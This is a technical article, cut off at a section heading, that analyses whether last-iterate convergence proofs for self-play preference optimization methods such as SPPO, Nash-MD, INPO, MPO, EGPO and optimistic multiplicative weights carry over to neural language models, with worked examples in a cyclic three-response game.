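# Do Last-Iterate Convergence Proofs for Self-Play Preference Optimization Survive Neural Network Training?

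## Preference games, self-play and the difference between last and average iterates

Self-play preference optimization methods fine-tune a language model on comparisons between its own responses. The model generates several responses to a prompt, a judge (a trained preference model or a second language model prompted for the task) estimates which of them people would prefer, and an update raises the probability of the winners. The process then repeats with the updated model. This amounts to a two-player game, and game theory has theorems about the long-run outcome of such play. Some concern the average of all the models a run produces. Others concern the last model, which is the one a developer would deploy, but most of these treat the model as a table with one adjustable number for every possible response. Language models are neural networks, and it is not at all obvious that the guarantees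 carry over to them.

The more common approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model that gives each response a single score and then trains the language model to score highly. Scores are usually related to choices through the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that y beats y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Scores put responses in a consistent order, but majority preferences can form a cycle. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three annotators rank three responses, from best to worst, as C-A-B, B-C-A and A-B-C. Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward that fitted these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

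Whether individuals have cyclic preferences is an old dispute, but a population can have them even when no individual does, as the example shows. Fitting a reward to such preferences can make the optimal policy unstable. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which brought the game formulation to language models, describes a population of three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. When one type is slightly rarer than the others, the best-fitting reward favours one response and the optimal policy produces only that response. When that type is slightly more common, the policy switches entirely to a different response. The game's equilibrium gives each of the three responses a probability near one third, and these probabilities change smoothly as the population changes.

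### The game, its equilibrium and its regularized version

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Write P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. The two directions sum to one, so a response ties with itself at 1/2. A policy π is a probability distribution over responses, and its win rate over another policy π′ is

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′),

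where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. In the preference game each player supplies a policy and receives its win rate as payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a policy

π⋆ = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists and that no policy beats it more than half the time. Both players face the same problem, so a single policy in play against its own copy is enough to search for it.

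The duality gap measures how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a policy, counted for both players:

Gap(π) = max P(π′ ≻ π) − min P(π ≻ π′) = 2 [max P(y ≻ π) − 1/2].

The last form holds because some single response y is always a best reply. The duality gap is zero exactly at equilibrium. Convergence proofs more often track the KL distance KL(π⋆‖π) = Σ π⋆(y) log(π⋆(y)/π(y)). Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) explain in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that a small KL distance guarantees a small duality gap, but a policy with a small gap can still be far from equilibrium in KL.

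Much of the literature solves an altered game. It adds a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, normally the model before preference training, so that the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖μ) + β KL(π′‖μ).

Munos and colleagues prove that this regularized game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it with the quantal response equilibrium, which economists use to model players who choose better options more often but not always. This equilibrium satisfies π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β). Uniqueness is convenient because preference matrices typically have infinitely many equilibria without the penalty, as Chen, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025). However, the penalty introduces a bias, since the regularized equilibrium generally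 differs from the equilibrium of the preferences themselves.

### Three responses in a cycle

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates all of this. Suppose response A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. This is the annotators' cycle with unanimous preferences instead of two-thirds majorities. The only equilibrium gives each response probability one third, and every response wins exactly half the time against that policy.

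The policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a duality gap of 0.20, because its best opponent, C, beats it 60% of the time. If this policy is also the reference, the regularized equilibrium for β = 0.1 is about (0.375, 0.278, 0.347), with a gap of about 0.10 in the original game. For β = 1, the equilibrium is about (0.51, 0.26, 0.23), and its gap of 0.25 is worse than the reference policy's.

The simplest self-play algorithm, multiplicative weights (also known as Hedge), has no penalty. It multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of η times its win rate against the current policy:

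πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) exp(η [P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2]) / Zₜ,

where the normalizer Zₜ makes the probabilities sum to one. Subtracting 1/2 from every win rate cancels in the normalization and keeps the arithmetic tidy. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, build their method, SPPO, on this rule. One step with η = 1 looks as follows.

| Response | Probability | Win rate against the policy | Multiplier | New probability |
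|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.55 | 1.051 | 0.523 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.35 | 0.861 | 0.257 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.60 | 1.105 | 0.220 |

Response C becomes more common, as it should, but so does A, which is already too common, because A beats B and there is still plenty of B. The KL distance from equilibrium rises from about 0.070 to 0.075, and the duality gap rises from 0.20 to 0.27. The policy has moved mostly around the equilibrium and slightly away from it.

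### Why the last policy drifts away

The outward movement has nothing to do with the choice of starting point. Whenever the equilibrium has full support, meaning that it gives every response positive probability, one line settles the matter:

KL(π⋆‖πₜ₊₁) − KL(π⋆‖πₜ) = log Zₜ ≥ η Σ πₜ(y) [P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2] = 0.

Substituting the update into the KL formula gives log Zₜ − η [P(π⋆ ≻ πₜ) − 1/2]. The second term is zero because π⋆ has full support. No response beats π⋆ more than half the time, and the responses' average win rate against π⋆, weighted by π⋆, is exactly one half, so every response, and therefore every policy, ties with π⋆. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The last step gives zero because a policy wins half its games against itself. Equality holds only when all win rates are the same, which happens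 only at equilibrium.

For small steps, the KL distance increases by about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates. In the worked step that variance is 0.01, which predicts an increase of 0.005, and the actual increase is 0.0049. Near the centre of this game, with η = 1, the policy takes about 22 steps to circle the equilibrium once, and the KL distance grows by about 8% at each step. A smaller η slows the drift but doesn't stop it. The distance stays constant only in the continuous-time limit, where the policy circles forever, as Lazarsfeld and colleagues review.

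Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, established the result for zero-sum games generally and showed that it still holds when step sizes decrease. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved it independently with much the same Jensen argument. Cheung also showed that, for any positive threshold, at least one probability is below it at every step after some point. If the full-support equilibrium is unique and the step size is small enough, certain probabilities come arbitrarily close to zero and recover infinitely often. For a deployed model, this would mean that stopping training somewhat earlier or later could change its behaviour a great deal. The drift can also be fast. *Hedging in games* (2020) shows that in Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game with two choices per player,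 the KL distance reaches 20 within on the order of 1/η² steps.

The full-support condition matters because, by Bailey and Piliouras's analysis, multiplicative weights converges when one response beats every other. The equilibrium is then that response alone. The problem arises when preferences are divided and the equilibrium has to mix several responses, which is also the case that motivated replacing rewards with a game.

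### Why the average converges all the same

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, state the two notions side by side. A run has last-iterate convergence if πₜ itself approaches an equilibrium as t grows, and average-iterate convergence if the uniform mixture π̄ of all policies so far does. Multiplicative weights has the latter property, provided the step size shrinks suitably with the length of the run. To see why, take logarithms of the update and add up n rounds. For every response y,

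log πₙ₊₁(y) = log π₁(y) + η Σₜ [P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2] − Σₜ log Zₜ.

The left side cannot exceed zero, because no probability exceeds one. Each log Zₜ is at most η²/8, by a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) for quantities between 0 and 1. Rearranging and dividing by ηn gives

P(y ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ log(1/π₁(y)) / (ηn) + η/8.

If a response kept beating the policies of the run, its probability would have to exceed 1, so no response can beat the mixture of those policies by much. In the three-response game, the policy over-produces A for a while, then C, then B, and the excesses largely cancel in the mixture. The log Zₜ that pushes the last policy outward appears here as the η/8 term, which looks harmless.

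With η proportional to 1/√n, the bound falls as 1/√n. The argument goes back to Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), and Wu and colleagues adapt it to prove that the duality gap of the mixture falls at that rate. If η stays constant, the η/8 term remains no matter how long the run is, and Cheung notes that this kind of analysis then leaves it unclear whether the average converges at all. Wu and colleagues' experiments used an η of about 1,000, which makes that term about 125. The bound is then uninformative, because a win rate can exceed one half by at most one half.

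A guarantee for the mixture is also awkward to use, because an operator must keep every policy from the run and pick one at random to answer each prompt. An eight-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand rounds would fill 16 terabytes. Averaging the networks' weights into one model takes little compute, but the result is not equivalent to the mixture because a network's output is not linear in its weights. Munos and colleagues experiment with a moving average of parameters, which they describe as a first-order approximation to the mixture. One could also train another model to imitate the mixture, but this would introduce another approximation. In practice developers deploy a single policy, usually a late one, and the guarantee for multiplicative weights does not cover it.

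This is why researchers study algorithms whose last policy provably converges. These algorithms damp the rotation with a KL penalty or anticipate the opponent's next move. Last-iterate convergence can be harder to achieve than average-iterate convergence. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reviews results showing that, when players observe only their own payoffs, the best possible rate for the duality gap after t rounds is t^(−1/2) for the average policy but t^(−1/3) in expectation for the last policy. The paper shows that the last policy can also reach t^(−1/2) when each player sees the opponent's actions as well. Preference training resembles this second setting, since the trainer sees both responses.

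### From the table to a language model

Chen and colleagues want an algorithm for language models to converge in its last iterate, use an update that a neural network can implement, and avoid solving an inner optimization problem at every round. Few of the methods they survey meet all three criteria. Even for those that do, training departs from the theory in four ways.

When a policy is stored as a table, raising one response's logit affects the others only through normalization. A neural network that replaces the table uses the same weights for all responses to all prompts, so an update to one response changes many others in ways the proofs do not describe. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem by assuming that the model can represent each exact update.

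Training uses estimated preferences instead of exact ones. A response's true win rate is an average over all the responses the current policy might generate and everyone who might judge the comparison. SPPO estimates it by sampling a handful of responses per prompt and comparing them with one another, using a judge model with 0.4 billion parameters. More samples reduce the sampling error but not the judge's errors.

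Most algorithms define the next policy as the exact solution of an optimization problem. Training takes a limited number of gradient steps, so it approaches that solution without reaching it. More steps bring the policy closer to the solution but require more computation.

Finally, training runs are short. The theorems describe behaviour as the number of rounds grows, but the sample responses in Wu and colleagues' paper come from three iterations. In the three-response game with η = 1, three rounds near the centre cover less than a seventh of one turn. Over so short an arc, an inward spiral looks much like an outward one.

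## How the tabular convergence proofs work and what they assume

Almost all the proofs concern a tabular softmax policy, which has one independent parameter, or logit, θ(y) for every response and sets π(y) ∝ exp(θ(y)). In logits, multiplicative weights is simple addition: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηPπₜ, where Pπ is the list of every response's win rate against π. The equilibrium condition of the regularized game is also simple in this form. It reads θ = θ_ref + Pπ/β, where θ_ref holds the logits of the reference policy μ. (Adding the same number to every logit leaves the policy unchanged, so such constants drop out throughout.) A natural algorithm moves the logits a fraction ηβ of the way towards the right-hand side:

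θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηβ)θₜ + ηβ(θ_ref + Pπₜ/β).

We call this the plain regularized update. It is online mirror descent on the regularized game. Setting β = 0 gives multiplicative weights again. A positive β pulls the logits slightly towards the reference before the update adds the win rates.

### How the penalty turns the spiral inward

In the three-response game with a uniform reference, the regularized equilibrium is the uniform policy for every β, so the penalty introduces no bias. Starting from the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), one step of multiplicative weights with η = 1 raises the KL distance to the equilibrium from 0.070 to 0.075. From the same policy, the plain regularized update with β = 0.1 gives about (0.506, 0.261, 0.233) and lowers the distance to 0.062.

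Close to the equilibrium the whole motion reduces to Pythagoras' theorem. Let d be a small deviation of the logits from their equilibrium values. The probabilities then deviate by d/3. The preference matrix of this game rotates that deviation by a quarter turn and multiplies its length by √3/2, so the win rates shift at a right angle to d, by 1/(2√3) of its length. One update therefore keeps (1 − ηβ) of the old deviation and adds η/(2√3) of its length sideways. The distance from equilibrium changes by the factor

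√((1 − ηβ)² + η²/12).

Without the penalty, this factor exceeds 1 for every step size. With it, the policy converges if η is below 2β/(β² + 1/12), which is about 2.1 at β = 0.1 and 0.24 at β = 0.01. A weaker penalty needs smaller steps because the penalty reduces the distance by an amount proportional to ηβ, while the rotation increases it by an amount proportional to η². The best step size is half the limit, which at β = 0.1 shortens the distance by 5.5% per update. Since KL is proportional to the squared distance, cutting it a hundredfold takes 41 updates at β = 0.1 and about 3,800 at β = 0.01.

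### The contraction argument

The linearization covers the neighbourhood of one equilibrium in one game. The general proofs replace the right angle with an identity that holds in every preference game. For any two policies p and q,

(p − q)ᵀP(p − q) = 0,

because the two directions of every comparison sum to one and the entries of p − q sum to zero.

Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, begin with an idealized update that uses the win rates against the next policy, Pπₜ₊₁, in place of Pπₜ. Write π_β for the regularized equilibrium. Subtracting the equilibrium condition from this update and taking the inner product with πₜ₊₁ − π_β makes the preference term vanish, by the identity. The logarithms that remain rearrange into KL distances:

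KL(π_β‖πₜ₊₁) + (1 − ηβ) KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ) + ηβ KL(πₜ₊₁‖π_β) = (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β‖πₜ).

No term on the left can be negative, so in any preference game and for any η up to 1/β, each update multiplies the distance to equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ. Nobody can run this update directly, because the policy it computes appears on both sides of the equation. At η = 1/β, a single step reaches the equilibrium, but computing that step is equivalent to solving the original problem.

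An update that a computer can carry out has to use win rates against a policy it already has. For the plain regularized update this adds an error to the right-hand side:

η(πₜ₊₁ − π_β)ᵀP(πₜ − πₜ₊₁).

The size of the error is at most ηL times the product of two distances, from πₜ₊₁ to π_β and from πₜ₊₁ to πₜ, each measured as a sum of absolute differences in probability. The constant L is the most that any win rate can change per unit of change in the policy. It is 1/2 in every preference game, regardless of the number of responses, because all win rates lie between 0 and 1. The two remaining KL terms on the left-hand side absorb the error if η is small enough.

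Magnetic mirror descent makes this precise. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced the algorithm for two-player zero-sum games generally, and Wang and colleagues adopted it for Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO). The next policy maximizes

P(π ≻ πₜ) − β KL(π‖μ) − (1/η) KL(π‖πₜ).

Solving for the logits gives (θₜ + ηβθ_ref + ηPπₜ)/(1 + ηβ), which is the plain regularized update with step size η/(1 + ηβ). The theorem that Wang and colleagues adopt requires η ≤ β/L² and guarantees that every update divides the KL distance by at least 1 + ηβ. A KL distance is at least half the square of the summed absolute differences between the two distributions (Pinsker's inequality), so the error term is at most KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ) + η²L² KL(πₜ₊₁‖π_β). The remaining terms in the proof offset this bound when η²L² ≤ ηβ,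 which is the same condition as η ≤ β/L².

With L = 1/2, the largest permitted step is 4β. At β = 0.1, reducing KL by a factor of 100 takes 118 updates. At β = 0.01, it takes about 11,500, because a weaker penalty reduces both the permitted step and the progress per unit of step.

### Nash-MD and INPO

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, changes the opponent. It compares responses with a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, proportional to πₜ^(1−ηβ) μ^(ηβ), and otherwise follows the plain regularized update. Their theorem states that

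KL(π_β‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β‖πₜ) + 2η².

With a constant step size, this bound levels off at 2η/β. If the step size shrinks as ηₜ = 2/(β(t + 2)), the KL distance after T updates is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, that bound takes about 80,000 updates to drop below 0.01.

Loose analysis does not fully explain the levelling-off. With a constant step size, Nash-MD's fixed point is where θ equals θ_ref plus 1/β times the win rates against the mixture, which generally differs from the regularized equilibrium. The two coincide in the three-response game with a uniform reference, so this game makes Nash-MD look better than it generally is. Here the mixture damps the rotation as well as the deviation, so each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by (1 − ηβ)√(1 + η²/12). At β = 0.1, the policy converges near the equilibrium for every step size up to 1/β. At β = 0.01, the mixture's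 advantage almost disappears, and the step-size limit is again 0.24.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the current policy as the opponent, so its theoretical form is exactly the plain regularized update. The convergence proof assumes that |log(π(y)/μ(y))| never exceeds some constant B for any policy π the run can reach. The resulting last-iterate bound is 32C²/(β²(T + 1)), where C is the larger of βB and 1. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) object that nobody verified this assumption and that verifying it is not straightforward.

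However, when a table starts at the reference and its updates are exact, the assumption follows from the update rule. Each new value of θ − θ_ref is a weighted average of its old value and Pπ/β. Every entry therefore stays between 0 and 1/β, and after normalization no log-ratio exceeds 1/β in absolute value, so B = 1/β and C = 1. The objection matters for neural networks because their gradient steps do not average logits in this way.

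INPO's update can also converge faster than its 1/T rate. Magnetic mirror descent is the same update with a rescaled step, so its linear rate applies to INPO's exact update at small constant steps. Zhou and colleagues overlook this result in their comparison table, which lists only average-iterate convergence for online mirror descent.

### Looking one step ahead

Extragradient methods reduce the error by predicting the next policy. EGPO first takes a trial step with the plain regularized update and obtains a provisional policy ρₜ. It then returns to θₜ and takes the step again, with win rates against ρₜ:

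θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηβ)θₜ + ηβ(θ_ref + Pρₜ/β).

Since ρₜ is close to πₜ₊₁, this approximates the idealized update, but it requires two sets of comparisons per update. The gain is largest when the penalty is weak. In the three-response game with β = 0.01 and η = 1, EGPO reduces the distance by about 5% per update, while the plain regularized update increases it by about 3%.

With exact win rates, EGPO's main theorem guarantees that each update multiplies the KL distance by at most 1 − ηβ, provided that η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of responses. Noisy estimates add a constant term to this bound. At β = 0.1, reducing the KL distance a hundredfold takes about 970 updates for 10 responses and 9,300 for 100. Magnetic mirror descent, a cruder algorithm, takes 118 in both cases.

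The explanation is one line of the appendix, where Zhou and colleagues bound the error term with a norm of the preference matrix that can be as large as |Y|. The largest single entry, which never exceeds 1, would suffice. With that substitution, their argument permits η up to 1/(β + 3), and the hundredfold reduction takes about 140 updates for any number of responses. The theorem of Cen and colleagues that EGPO extends already has this form. It covers an entropy penalty, equivalent to a uniform reference, and allows step sizes up to 1/(β + 2‖A‖∞), where ‖A‖∞ is the largest payoff in absolute value. For payoffs of at most 1, this gives 95 updates at β = 0.1 and about 920 at β = 0.01. The number of updates grows as 1/β, compared with 1/β² for magnetic mirror descent.

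### What the constants mean for token sequences

For a language model, |Y| is the number of possible token sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 100, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses. EGPO's published condition would then require a step size near 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, which is too small to represent in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, and the hundredfold cut would take about 10⁴⁷² updates. As stated, the theorem guarantees nothing about any feasible training run, even one with a perfect table.

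The condition for magnetic mirror descent stays the same at this size. If training begins at the reference μ, the starting distance is KL(π_β‖μ), which is at most 1/(2β) at any size, or 5 at β = 0.1, because a player at the regularized equilibrium cannot gain by switching to μ. The figure of 118 updates therefore holds for token sequences too.

The rate does not depend on |Y|, the number of possible responses, which removes one objection to applying the theorem to language models. But the rate counts updates of a table with 10⁴⁷⁰ entries, each of which moves by the exact win rate of its own response, and no computer can perform even one such update. A network makes the problem tractable, but its shared weights change the direction in which the logits move. The contraction argument requires the logits to move along Pπ, because the preference term vanishes only in that case.

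### Reaching the equilibrium of the original game

All these rates are for convergence to the regularized equilibrium. The simplest way to approach the original equilibrium is to make β small. EGPO's second theorem does this with a uniform reference and β = δ/(4 log|Y|). The duality gap of the last policy then falls below δ after a number of updates proportional to 1/(ηδ), up to logarithmic factors. For δ = 0.01, β is about 0.001 with 10 responses and about 2 × 10⁻⁶ with the 100-token sequences. The uniform reference also gives meaningless strings the same probability as sensible answers, whereas the usual practice is to penalize distance from a trained model.

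MPO keeps β fixed, solves the regularized game, makes the solution the new reference and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence of solutions converges, and that each solution is strictly closer in KL to the set of equilibria of the original game than the one before, unless it already belongs to that set. In the three-response game with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the first reference and β = 0.1, one replacement cuts the KL distance from 0.070 to 0.008. With β = 1, the distance falls only to 0.065 and the duality gap rises, so a developer who tracked win rates would see the policy get worse even though the theorem holds.

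The theorem on replaced references gives no rate, so Zhou and colleagues describe MPO's convergence to the original equilibrium as asymptotic. Chen and colleagues list MPO as needing on the order of 1/δ² updates to reach a gap of δ. That rate comes from fixing a uniform reference and setting β proportional to δ, since magnetic mirror descent takes about 1/β² updates, so it doesn't describe the scheme that replaces the reference.

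Optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) needs no penalty. It extrapolates from the last two sets of win rates:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(2Pπₜ − Pπₜ₋₁).

The update is computed as if win rates will change next time by as much as they just changed. In the three-response game with η = 1, this reduces the distance by 4.7% per update, whereas ordinary multiplicative weights increases it by 4%.

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that OMWU's last policy converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, proved a linear convergence rate under the same assumption. Uniqueness is hard to defend for text because if two paraphrases in the equilibrium's support do equally well against every response, any split of their combined probability between them also gives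 an equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues assume that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, rather than that the equilibrium is unique. Under this assumption, the policy may oscillate during a burn-in period, after which the KL distance falls at a linear rate. Their result requires η below 1 in a preference game. The constants depend on ε, the smallest probability in the limiting equilibrium, and on a measure of how strongly win rates react when a policy is away from equilibrium. The burn-in bound contains the factor |Y|²/ε⁶, which is 10⁸ for ten equally likely responses, compared with 10⁴⁰ for the corresponding factor in the analysis by Wei and colleagues.

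For language, though, the assumption is no easier to satisfy than uniqueness. Every response must tie with a full-support equilibrium, so one string of random characters that loses to all sensible answers violates the assumption.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) removes both assumptions. It proves that the last policy converges to an equilibrium if η is below 1/(3L), which is 2/3 in a preference game, and if the starting policy gives every response positive probability. The theorem does not give a convergence rate. The difficulty was that OMWU can slow down either because it is near an equilibrium or because some probability is so close to zero that multiplying it changes little. With ChatGPT's help, Orabona found the argument that rules out convergence to a non-equilibrium policy in the second case.

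### Convergence can be arbitrarily slow

OMWU cannot have a last-iterate convergence rate that depends only on the size of the game. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) gives a family of games with two choices per player, indexed by a small number δ, in which the duality gap after 1/δ rounds is still above a constant that does not depend on δ. Each game has a unique equilibrium, in which one player makes one of the choices with probability about δ.

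The delay comes from accumulated logits. Early in the run that choice does badly, so its logit falls far behind. In a simulation with δ = 0.01, its probability dropped below e⁻⁵⁰, and tracking it required 1,000 digits of precision. When the opponent's play changes and the choice becomes the better one, OMWU first has to close the whole gap, while the opponent keeps moving and overshoots the equilibrium. The cycles shrink, but this takes longer when δ is smaller.

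These games are not preference games because the players have different roles, but a standard construction converts each one into a preference game with four responses. Each response specifies one choice for each role, and the payoff averages over the two ways of assigning the roles. From a uniform start, OMWU keeps the two choices independent and updates each as it would in the original game with half the step size, and the duality gap is the same. The new game has a full-support equilibrium, so the theorem of Chen and colleagues applies to it. There is no contradiction, because ε is about δ/2 and their burn-in bound grows without limit as ε shrinks.

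Cai and colleagues attribute OMWU's slow convergence to a lack of forgetting, since win rates from the first round count as much in the logits as recent ones. A KL penalty introduces forgetting by discounting old win rates geometrically, by a factor of 1 − ηβ per update. This explains how Cen and colleagues can guarantee a duality gap of δ in about 1/δ updates, up to logarithmic factors, for all games with bounded payoffs, provided they choose β to suit δ. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which adjusts probabilities directly, forgets without a penalty, and its duality gap falls as 1/√T at worst. But it has to project each update back onto the set of valid distributions, which Zhou and colleagues consider intractable for a neural network.

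### Does ONPO have a last-iterate guarantee?

Papers disagree about whether Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), which applies optimistic mirror descent to the unregularized preference game, has a last-iterate guarantee. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the duality gap of the average policy falls as 1/T. It also states a linear rate for the last policy, provided the equilibrium is unique and η ≤ 1/8. Both Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues list ONPO as having a guarantee only for the average policy.

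ONPO does have the guarantee under the stated conditions, because its exact update is OMWU and the proof by Wei and colleagues applies. Chen and colleagues credit that work with proving linear convergence for OMWU when the equilibrium is unique, so their two tables are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues' own theorem also covers ONPO's exact update, as does Orabona's. Linear convergence is a modest guarantee, however, because the rate depends on the game and can be arbitrarily slow, as the construction by Cai and colleagues shows.

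The table below lists the guarantees for the last policy, all of which assume a tabular policy and exact win rates. The number of responses is n, and the number of updates is T.

| Algorithm | Target equilibrium | Rate for the last policy | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | Regularized | KL shrinks by 1/(1 + ηβ) per update | η ≤ β/L², or 4β in a preference game |
| Nash-MD | Regularized | KL ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)) | Step size 2/(β(t + 2)) |
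| INPO | Regularized | KL ≤ 32C²/(β²(T + 1)) | Shrinking step; log-ratios to the reference at most B |
| Extragradient with entropy penalty | Regularized, uniform reference | KL shrinks by 1 − ηβ per update | η ≤ 1/(β + 2) for payoffs of at most 1 |
| EGPO | Regularized | KL shrinks by 1 − ηβ per update | η ≤ 1/(β + 2n + 1) |
| EGPO with small β | Original, to within a gap of δ | About 1/(ηδ) updates | Uniform reference; β = δ/(4 log n); same limit on η |
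| MPO with replaced reference | Original | Converges, no rate | Solution of each regularized game |
| OMWU and ONPO | Original | Linear, depends on the game | Unique equilibrium; η ≤ 1/8 |
| OMWU | Original | Linear after a burn-in, depends on the game | An equilibrium with full support; η < 1 |
| OMWU | Original | Converges, no rate | η < 2/3; full-support start |

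## Estimating preferences from samples and learned judges

All these guarantees assume exact win rates, but in practice the trainer has to estimate them, usually from a judge model's comparisons. Random noise is the mildest resulting problem because it averages out as comparisons accumulate. Poor coverage is harder to fix because the comparisons don't measure the quality of responses the trainer never samples. Judge bias, a consistent difference between the judge's preferences and people's, remains no matter how many comparisons the trainer collects.

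### Random noise and the EGPO floor

In the comparison of algorithms that Zhou and colleagues compiled, only EGPO has a guarantee for noisy win rates. Their theorem adds a random error to each win rate, in both the trial step and the final step of every update. The errors must average zero, be independent across responses and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². After T updates, the expected KL distance satisfies

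E[KL(π_β‖π_T)] ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T KL(π_β‖π₀) + 4σ² log(3|Y|)/β.

The first term shrinks at the same rate as it does without noise. The second is a floor that further updates cannot lower.

Suppose the trainer estimates each win rate from one yes/no comparison between the response and an opponent drawn from the current policy. Any estimate between 0 and 1 meets the tail condition with σ² = 1/4. For 10 responses and β = 0.1, the floor is log(30)/0.1, or about 34 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). A run that starts at the reference begins at most 5 nats from the equilibrium, so the guarantee doesn't show that training brings the policy any closer.

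Averaging m labels divides the floor by m, so lowering it to 0.1 nat takes about 340 labels per response. EGPO estimates every win rate twice per update, so each update takes 6,800 labels for a single prompt. The theorem requires 970 updates for a hundredfold reduction, which brings the total to about 6.6 million labels. At a distance of 0.1 nat, a response's win rate against the policy can still differ by 0.22 from its win rate against the equilibrium.

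This is only an upper bound, and it can be very loose. In the three-response game with a uniform reference, β = 0.1 and the largest step size the theorem permits, the formula gives a floor of 22 nats for single labels, while linearizing the update around the equilibrium gives a long-run average distance of about 0.06 nats. The errors of successive updates partly cancel, so for small steps the distance settles near ησ²/(6β). This value shrinks in proportion to the step size η, whereas the theorem's floor does not depend on η. A trainer can therefore reduce noise by taking smaller steps instead of collecting more labels per step, although the total number of labels stays about the same.

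The assumptions matter more than the constant. Independence fails when the trainer compares several responses with the same few opponents, as is usually done to reduce the number of labels. The errors must also average zero, which rules out any judge bias. Finally, the theorem needs an estimate for every possible response, and there are 10⁴⁷⁰ of the 100-token sequences from the previous section. Each would need about 108,000 labels instead of 340, since the floor grows only with the logarithm of |Y|.

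### How SPPO estimates win rates

SPPO samples five responses to each prompt and compares them using a small judge model, PairRM. Each response's estimated win rate is its average win probability against all five, counting itself as a tie. PairRM returns a probability instead of a yes/no label, so most of the noise comes from comparing each response with only four others. If the comparisons are close to decisive and the responses are evenly matched, the standard error is about 0.2. Wu and colleagues multiply win rates by η = 1,000 to obtain the target for the change in log-probability, so an error of 0.2 in the win rate becomes an error of 200 in the target.

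The exact target also contains the normalizer log Zₜ. The trainer could estimate it from additional samples and judge queries, but Wu and colleagues replace it with a constant, η/2. This is equivalent to setting log Zₜ to zero in the centred form of the update, which subtracts 1/2 from every win rate. They justify the constant by assuming that every comparison is decisive and that either response is equally likely to win. With many responses, all win rates then approach one half, leaving nothing to learn. Otherwise, the centred log Zₜ is positive, by the Jensen argument that explained the outward drift.

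The policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the three-response game shows how much the constant can matter. Its win rates are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.60. With η = 1, log Zₜ is 0.005 and the approximation is harmless. With η = 1,000, log Zₜ is about 98, and the exact update gives nearly all the probability to C. SPPO's targets require the log-probabilities of A, B and C to change by +50, −150 and +100. No policy can do this, since A's probability can at most double and C's can at most rise fivefold. The tabular policy that minimizes SPPO's squared loss gives about 0.56 to A and 0.44 to C. It is better than the exact update, with a duality gap of 0.56 rather than 1, but it is not the multiplicative-weights step that the convergence theorem describes.

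SPPO then trains only on the responses with the highest and lowest average scores. Because it uses the same comparisons to choose these responses and to estimate their win rates, it tends to overestimate the win rate of the highest-scoring response and underestimate that of the lowest-scoring one.

Wu and colleagues tested a cruder estimate that compares the selected winner only with the selected loser. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, and adjusted the scores for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. After three rounds, the cruder estimate scored 28.3% and the full one 28.5%. They conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the win rates. The results support this conclusion for benchmark scores, but policies with similar scores can be at different distances from equilibrium.

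### How INPO avoids estimating them

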